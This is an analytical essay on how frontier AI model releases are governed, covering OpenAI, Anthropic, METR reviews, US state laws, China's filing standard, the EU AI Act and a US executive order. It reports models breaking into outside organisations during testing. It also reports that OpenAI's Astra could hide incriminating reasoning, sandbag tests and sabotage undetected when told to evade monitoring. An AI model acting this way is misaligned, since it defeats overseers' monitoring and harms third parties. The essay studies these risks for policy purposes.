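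OpenAI was late to update its safety framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, discussed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had paused work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for deployment, and put its largest training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching levels that its writers had only imagined.

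The threshold had therefore worked as a warning, but it was less useful for deciding what to do next because OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would allow development to resume.

A model can cause harm before anybody decides to release it, so decisions to train or test a model need scrutiny similar to that given to release decisions. In a separate incident that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then introduced monitoring that examines a model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document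 safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success.

On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model broadly two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the evidence on both sides:

- Astra was much harder to trick into giving forbidden help than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, it also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.
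- Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that it produces before an answer, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

OpenAI concluded that the first set of findings, together with new safeguards, justified the release, and noted that the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it. That is a fair reason to think ordinary use is less dangerous, but it still leaves a problem for a safety argument based on monitoring. If a model can hide bad intentions when asked, good monitoring results are weaker evidence that it has none. No formula determines how many fewer flags would compensate for this, so someone at OpenAI had to judge whether the reduction was enough.

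Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cyber functions and warned that safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI let the public use Astra but limited what most people could do with it. The two companies also made their decisions five months apart, during which attackers gained alternatives and developers had time to improve safeguards. The two releases show that a framework with a cyber threshold can lead to a broader release than one without it, but they are not enough to conclude that one company was more careful.

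How well OpenAI's procedure works also depends on the staff who supply the evidence. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### METR's review: the same verdict for different reasons

Readers of a company's safety report usually have to take the company's word for much of the evidence. In October 2026, METR published a review of the claim in Anthropic's risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging safety research.

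METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. METR also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

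Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to be able to cause one, to attempt it, and to escape detection. The risk is then the product of the three probabilities.

| Why the risk is low | Able | Would attempt it if able | Would escape detection | Risk now | Risk once a model is certainly able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour and monitoring | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Limited capability | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

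Both rows support the same conclusion today. With a more capable model, the risk doubles in the top row and rises a hundredfold in the bottom row. A company that believed it was in the top row could release the next model with much the same safeguards, while a company in the bottom row would need new ones first. The calculation makes the top row look safer than it is, because it assumes that a more capable model is no better at hiding. OpenAI's findings about Astra suggest that monitoring can become less reliable as models improve.

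In its policy, Anthropic accepts that the first arguments about misalignment may rest largely on what models cannot do, and expects later ones to need evidence about monitoring, restrictions on the model and its tendency to deceive. Inability is already becoming harder to show. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

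METR's disagreement shows that the evidence for the good behaviour of Anthropic's models was weak on its own, not that the models are misaligned. That evidence may still have been enough for the July models, because there were several independent reasons to think the risk was low, and they did not all need to be strong. An official deciding about a later model could not simply reuse the earlier verdict and would want to know how much stronger the evidence on behaviour and monitoring had become.

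The timing also limited the review's influence. METR published it on 20 October, four weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's standard procedure includes a similar delay. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report before the board and the Trust see it. An outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but has not yet committed to this.

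### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outside experts can work faster and ask better questions if they do not have to wait for a finished report. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

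In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if it postpones a warning until after the launch.

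The arrangements give the assessors access and a chance to give their views, but no power to stop a release. The comparison with banking is therefore incomplete, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave. METR is a private organisation that works inside Anthropic by agreement. If it found a serious problem, it could tell management, publish what it was allowed to, and rely on employees, customers or governments to respond.

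Publication can still put pressure on a company, particularly if readers know how much it has removed. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report, and outside reviewers assess whether the redactions are reasonable. The reviewers may criticise both the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewer, which makes it harder for management to pick a friendly one.

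Independence also depends on money and personal ties. Anthropic says reviewers should not depend entirely on work with AI companies for their income or reputation, and that neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. This rules out obvious conflicts, but few organisations have the necessary expertise. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, now has staff inside Anthropic, assesses OpenAI and advised Amazon on its framework. It may have earned these roles through good work, but outside scrutiny of the industry would suffer if METR consistently overlooked a problem or lost the companies' trust.

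### What three state laws require

Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR and rewrite its own policy, but state law makes some of these commitments harder to abandon. GovAI notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act built on company frameworks. The laws mostly require large developers to do openly what the leading ones had already begun to do voluntarily.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers | State permission needed for release? |
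|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register; publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 | No |

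California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risk, and review the results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or at the time of release, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is higher, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

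A developer must meet these duties to release a model lawfully, but no official reads the report and decides whether the model is safe enough. The law still restricts release indirectly, because a developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company promised not to deploy a certain kind of model without tested safeguards and then deployed one without them, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. But the company writes the promise itself and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

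A company's legally enforceable commitments may also be narrower than its main safety policy. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI (2026) did the same in May, publishing a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations and keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its wider practices, some of which go beyond the law. To find out whether OpenAI's chief executive could lawfully ignore a recommendation, a reader would have to check the *Frontier Governance Framework* first.

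Legislators softened the California bill before it passed, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest to which the main duties apply, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Legislators also exempted assessments of models used only inside the company from public disclosure. Developers instead send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. The public may therefore learn little about the kind of risk that led to the Hugging Face break-in unless an incident occurs and somebody discloses it.

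New York came closer to restricting release with a bill that its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have made the initial judgment, but the state could have challenged it in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the remaining duties.

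Courts could have enforced the ban even against a company that had promised nothing. But judges would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, using the same incomplete evidence over which METR and Anthropic disagreed. Supporters of disclosure laws can reasonably argue that a state should learn how developers make these decisions before overruling them. That argument holds only if the disclosures are accurate and complete enough to learn from.

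Illinois addresses that problem most directly. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Models don't have to pass an audit before launch, and a company may release several between audits. But from 2028 the law will require large developers to undergo outside audits, whereas METR's staff work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies agreed to it.

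## China and the European Union: tests written into law

Chinese law comes much closer than the Illinois audits to requiring companies to pass a test before launch. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must assess its safety and register it with the state, and a national standard sets the scores the chatbot should reach. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but leaves the release decision to the developers. Its regulator can check their reasoning and, if necessary, order a model off the market.

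### Registration before launch in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Some providers must carry out a security assessment and file their service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). This requirement covers services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes most public chatbots. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to file.

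The provider tests the service itself or hires an evaluator, then submits the results and supporting documents to the regulator's provincial office. If that office is satisfied, it passes the filing to the national regulator. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials also tested companies' models with batches of questions and reviewed their training data. An employee of one company said it had failed at first for reasons that were unclear to it, and that the whole process had taken months.

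The regulator can refuse to register the service, and the company then cannot lawfully open it to the public. In practice, the "filing" is therefore an application for approval. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. It does not list those it refused, so outsiders cannot tell how often filings fail or why.

The pass marks come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Its predecessor, a technical document called TC260-003, was meant for providers "carrying out safety assessments", according to *Basic Safety Requirements for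 Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The 2025 standard is also a reference for regulators and outside evaluators.

GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the pass marks are not legally binding on their own. The legal duty to assess and file comes from the Interim Measures, and the standard is meant to support that filing. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* likewise describes an earlier draft as a supporting document with more specific and practical requirements. A company with a lower score could still argue that its service is safe, but it would have to make that case to the officials who decide whether it may launch.

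### From a score to a launch

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

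The standard applies to a company building a chatbot even while it is collecting training data. The company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After the company filters the data, people check at least 4,000 items and should find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software also checks a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample should pass.

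The company then needs three banks of questions, which it should update at least once a month:

- at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks
- at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs"

Testers draw random samples from each bank. The results below are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks are those of the standard.

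| Check | Sample | Pass mark | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 924 | 918 | 921 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 941 | 935 | 938 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 291 | 279 | 287 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 27 | 11 | 14 |
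| Result | | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first version fails because it refuses 9% of the questions it should answer. The company retrains it to discuss history more freely, but the second version answers too many forbidden questions. The third version passes all four checks, and the company can include the results in its filing. Without the limit on unnecessary refusals, the first version would have passed, and a company could satisfy the censors by building a chatbot that avoided politics altogether.

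Only the 90% mark for acceptable answers is in the main text of the standard. The refusal rates, sample sizes and question banks are in an appendix of reference methods, which gives officials and companies some room to agree on a different test.

### What the Chinese score measures

The refusal checks are what other AI testing calls a safeguard evaluation, and the 90% mark measures how a model behaves when asked provocative questions. The mark applies to the model's answers before any filter removes the bad ones, so users of the finished service may see fewer failures than the score suggests. None of the 31 risks is about how well a model could carry out a cyberattack or help design a biological weapon, although some answers to such requests might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could pass if it gave acceptable answers.

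A chatbot can also score well overall while failing completely on particular risks. The bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 12 commercial and personal-rights risks. If the testers draw 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, they will get about 10 on each of these risks. A chatbot could give unacceptable answers to every question on ten of them, including privacy and defamation, and still score 90%. The standard counts every unacceptable answer equally, however much harm it might do.

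Chance also affects the results, particularly in the smaller samples. A chatbot that would refuse 94% of all forbidden questions falls short of the standard, but it would still pass a random test of 300 questions about 28% of the time. With three tries on fresh questions, its chance of passing at least once would be above 60%. The company also writes the questions. The standard encourages companies to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, so scores may be too high if the training and test questions overlap. Officials can correct for this by using their own questions.

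Officials still have discretion after a model passes. "Harming the national image" has no fixed meaning, and one of the eight political risks is any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. A company can therefore meet every numerical target and still disagree with the regulator about a particular answer. After launch, the company must monitor the service, handle complaints and reassess the model after important updates. The standard also recommends that the company update its list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week. The authorities can order a provider that breaks the rules to correct the problem or suspend the service.

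The main argument for the Chinese system is that the state can examine a service before the public uses it. Carvao notes that enforcement after a release may come too late. Companies can also learn from the published marks what to prepare for, while most developers elsewhere can find out less about how a government would judge their models.

The main criticism is that the system serves censorship as well as safety. Carvao describes it as closely tied to information control and state supervision. The same test can stop a chatbot from encouraging violence and from criticising the government, and a company cannot choose to pass only the part about violence. CSET, which also translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, considers it unclear whether the stricter requirements can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

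### The European duty to evaluate and to justify release

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

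Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (red teaming). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Unlike the Chinese standard, Article 55 contains no list of questions and no pass mark, so a provider could carry out the evaluation correctly and still not know whether the result was good enough.

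The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with that problem by requiring providers that sign it to justify their decisions in writing. A provider must define levels of risk in advance, explain how it will determine whether each risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for error. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must then send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

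Company safety frameworks contain similar judgements, but under the code a regulator receives the reasoning and can challenge it. The company still decides how much risk the public should bear, and it has a financial interest in that decision. The code partly offsets this by calling for independent outside evaluators in many cases. The European Commission has been working with experts on what qualifications and independence these evaluators need.

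Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Most of the relevant providers signed. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

### The AI Office's powers

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It depended on goodwill for access to models, as the UK's AISI does. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model in 2026 while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. A Commission spokesman said that once its powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed.

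Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that material is not enough to judge whether a provider complies or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

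The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what access can mean:

- The Commission can ask for source code, model weights and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state. It can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more.
- The provider may not impose technical restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require it to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.
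- When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with the provider, or with another provider, in at least the previous 12 months.

These rights go well beyond what AISI or the US centre CAISI can insist on. Switching off the logs keeps the test questions out of the developer's training data. The rule on contracts protects independence but may make it harder to appoint organisations such as METR because of their work with developers.

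Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Officials have to decide whether the evidence is serious enough and which measure is proportionate, since no score triggers these measures automatically. The same authority may therefore both evaluate a model and decide what to do about the result. The American committee of 1983 would have accepted this as long as the two tasks stayed distinct.

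The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has provisionally found a breach of the Act and the matter is urgent because serious harm is imminent. This is the closest that EU law comes to a veto over the release of a general-purpose model, since routine releases need no permission.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. A recall would not remove copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded.

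### High-risk systems: assessment before sale

The AI Act does require an assessment before sale for another group of products, which it calls high-risk systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI used for safety in regulated products such as medical devices. In this conformity assessment, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then applies the CE marking, a label declaring that the product meets EU rules.

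For most uses, such as recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself, just as a carmaker in the United States certifies its own compliance. For certain biometric systems and many regulated products, the provider cannot sell the product without approval from an independent organisation called a notified body.

| | Tests | Decides on launch | State permission needed first? | If something is wrong |
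|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in China | The provider or a hired evaluator; officials may test too | The Cyberspace Administration, by registering it | Yes | Officials refuse registration, or later order corrections or suspension |
| Most capable general-purpose models in the EU | The provider, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office if it chooses | The provider | No | The Commission demands changes, restricts or recalls the model, or imposes a fine |
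| High-risk system in the EU | The provider; a notified body in some cases | The provider, once the system conforms | No, though some need a notified body's certificate | National authorities order corrections, withdrawal or recall |

The EU requires a check before sale for a program that sorts job applications, but not for a model that can break into company networks. The difference has a technical reason. A high-risk system has an "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use its provider specifies, and an assessor can test whether the system serves that purpose safely. If the provider later changes the purpose or makes certain other major changes, the system needs a new assessment. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, which is also why drug approval is an awkward precedent for it. This still leaves a gap in protection, because nobody outside the company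 has to agree that the more dangerous product is ready.

The assessment before sale is not yet required. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted on 8 July, delayed the rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027 respectively. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendments were still being negotiated.

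Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before deployment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until January 2027. A public body using recruitment software, for example, would still have to make its own decision to deploy it even if the software had a CE marking, just as an agency must with a FedRAMP-certified product.

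### Enforcement since August 2026

In its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not sufficient. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

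Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

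According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked leading providers about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more, including how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, an evaluation of its own under Article 92, or an order to restrict a model.

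The main defence of the European approach is that models do not have to queue for official approval, while the regulator still has strong powers over those that cause concern. Officials do not have to set a single pass mark for a product with many uses, and they can demand new evidence when a model's abilities or users change. Providers also stay responsible for their decisions to release models, because they cannot point to an official approval if something goes wrong.

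In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as evaluation results and figures for computing power. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

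The right to inspect a model's weights is of little use without people who know what to look for, so the AI Office's capacity is a fair concern. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no enforcement powers. Lawfare cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

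The law may also have a gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments kept this exemption. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the exemption puts the companies' internal tests outside the Commission's authority.

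The Commission could respond that Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks arising from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into another company's servers is certainly acting in the real world, but legislators apparently had planned trials in mind, and a court might not treat an accidental escape as one. If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission could recall a model already on sale, but it could not use the Act to punish careless testing of an unreleased one, even if that model broke into somebody else's computers.

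## Executive Order 14409 and the phrase "proven safe"

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer decides whether to release a general-purpose model, and the Commission can intervene. American federal policy is less clear. Its central text is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Four weeks earlier, one of his advisers had compared the planned policy to drug approval, but the order contains no approval procedure.

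### Hassett's remark and the retreat from it

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business on 6 May that the administration was considering an executive order on AI models that create security vulnerabilities. According to MeriTalk, he said the models should go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The process would probably apply first to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Hassett added that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was working with Anthropic to ensure the model was "tested left and right, to make sure that it doesn't cause any harm".

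Hassett's remarks combine an evaluation of a model, a judgement about risk (that the model is safe), and an approval regime in which release waits for that judgement. No amount of testing could provide the proof he described, because testers can only report what happened under the conditions they tried. Taken literally, his standard would be stricter than the FDA's, which allows drugs with known side effects, such as aducanumab, if the agency judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

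Hassett may have meant only that the government should examine a dangerous model before the public could use it. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) described the order's aim as protecting business and government networks from cyber risks, which is much narrower than making AI safe.

Other officials distanced themselves from the comparison. That evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, told Fox Business that the real issue was the cyber capability that Chinese and other models would soon have. According to Tech Policy Press, he preferred to harden American systems without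 constraining American companies. Neither statement settled whether officials would decide if a model could be released. Wiles's promise not to pick winners doesn't rule out an approval body, because such a body could treat every applicant alike.

Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the text and feared losing America's lead over China. He signed the June version without a ceremony, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026).

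### Section 3, step by step

The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", gave officials 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The treasury secretary shares the task with the National Security Agency (NSA), which is an intelligence agency, and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They must consult NIST, among others, but the order does not mention NIST's testing centre, CAISI.

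| Step in Section 3 | Kind of step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmark | Measurement | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Classification, by a rule that somebody must choose | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| Designate a particular model as covered | Classification | The director of the NSA, on the usual reading |
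| Give the government access for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Access | The developer, if it takes part |
| Select the trusted partners who get early access | Decision about a limited release | The developer and the government together |
| Disclaim any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement | Leaves the decision on wider release with the developer | Nobody new |

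Only the first step is an evaluation, and it covers a single subject. A model could score low on the cyber benchmark and still give useful help with a biological weapon. The order also does not mention testing safeguards, so a high score would not show how much of a model's ability an ordinary user could access.

Setting the threshold is a policy choice, since a low one would cover more models and a high one would miss some dangerous ones. The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or designating each model, and most commentators assume that the director does both. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute,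 who broadly welcomed the order, told O'Brien that so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He thought the government could use that discretion against a company it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Readers have often misread this. O'Brien, for example, describes a review lasting up to a month before models' public release. If a developer plans to give partners the model on 1 March 2027, government testers could have it from 30 January at the earliest. The public might get it weeks or years later, or never, because the order sets no date for a general release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still be within the terms.

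Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order does not specify what the access period is for or what follows it. The government and a developer could agree to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. Section 3 gives officials a share in a release decision only in choosing those partners. It states two goals for the choice, secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria for who qualifies and no rule for what happens if the government and the developer disagree.

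The disclaimer, Section 3(c), provides only that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a new licensing system. This is narrower than its supporters suggested. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the order "expressly forbids" such a system. Section 5 leaves federal agencies' existing legal powers intact and adds that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. If a federal agency stopped a company from releasing a model, the company therefore could not sue based on the disclaimer. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

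Just Security also argues that the president gave up little by including the disclaimer, because he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and the order cites none.

None of the six steps defines what result would make a model fit for release. A designation means that a model is capable enough to matter. A covered model with strong safeguards might be ready for the public, while a model below the threshold might be unready for reasons unrelated to hacking. The order has no procedure for retesting a model after its developer improves the safeguards, and it names nobody to accept the residual risk, as an authorizing official does for a federal computer system. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration was already running a licensing system in practice. It added that nobody, apparently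 including the administration, knew what standards a company had to meet before officials would be comfortable with a broad release.

### How the wording misleads

Hassett's phrase was unusually blunt, but the confusion behind it is common in AI policy. Part of it comes from the expression "safety testing". In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU gave developers of frontier AI a particular responsibility for "ensuring the safety of these AI systems", including "through systems for safety testing". This wording suggests that testing makes a system safe, but a test only produces information, which somebody may or may not act on. A reader could also reasonably assume that a model that has been through safety testing has been found safe, though AISI ruled out that reading of its own tests in 2024.

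People also use the word "safety" for tests that have little to do with it. The Reuters article *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes the administration's tests as measuring the hacking capabilities of advanced models. The article's text is accurate, but someone who read only the headline would think the government was checking whether the models were safe.

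"Pre-deployment" causes a different misunderstanding, because people associate a check before launch with permission to launch. The Congressional Research Service quotes NIST's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as giving NIST access to models "prior to and following their public release". Testing that continues after a release cannot be a condition of it. The same report describes a bill in Congress that would "mandate pre-deployment evaluation" of certain models. Requiring a test before launch goes further than voluntary access, but it doesn't require the model to pass. Ropes & Gray also uses "pre-deployment evaluation" for the process in the June order, and calls the NSA's part in it a "gatekeeper role". Because the term applies to all these arrangements, a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone may refuse a release.

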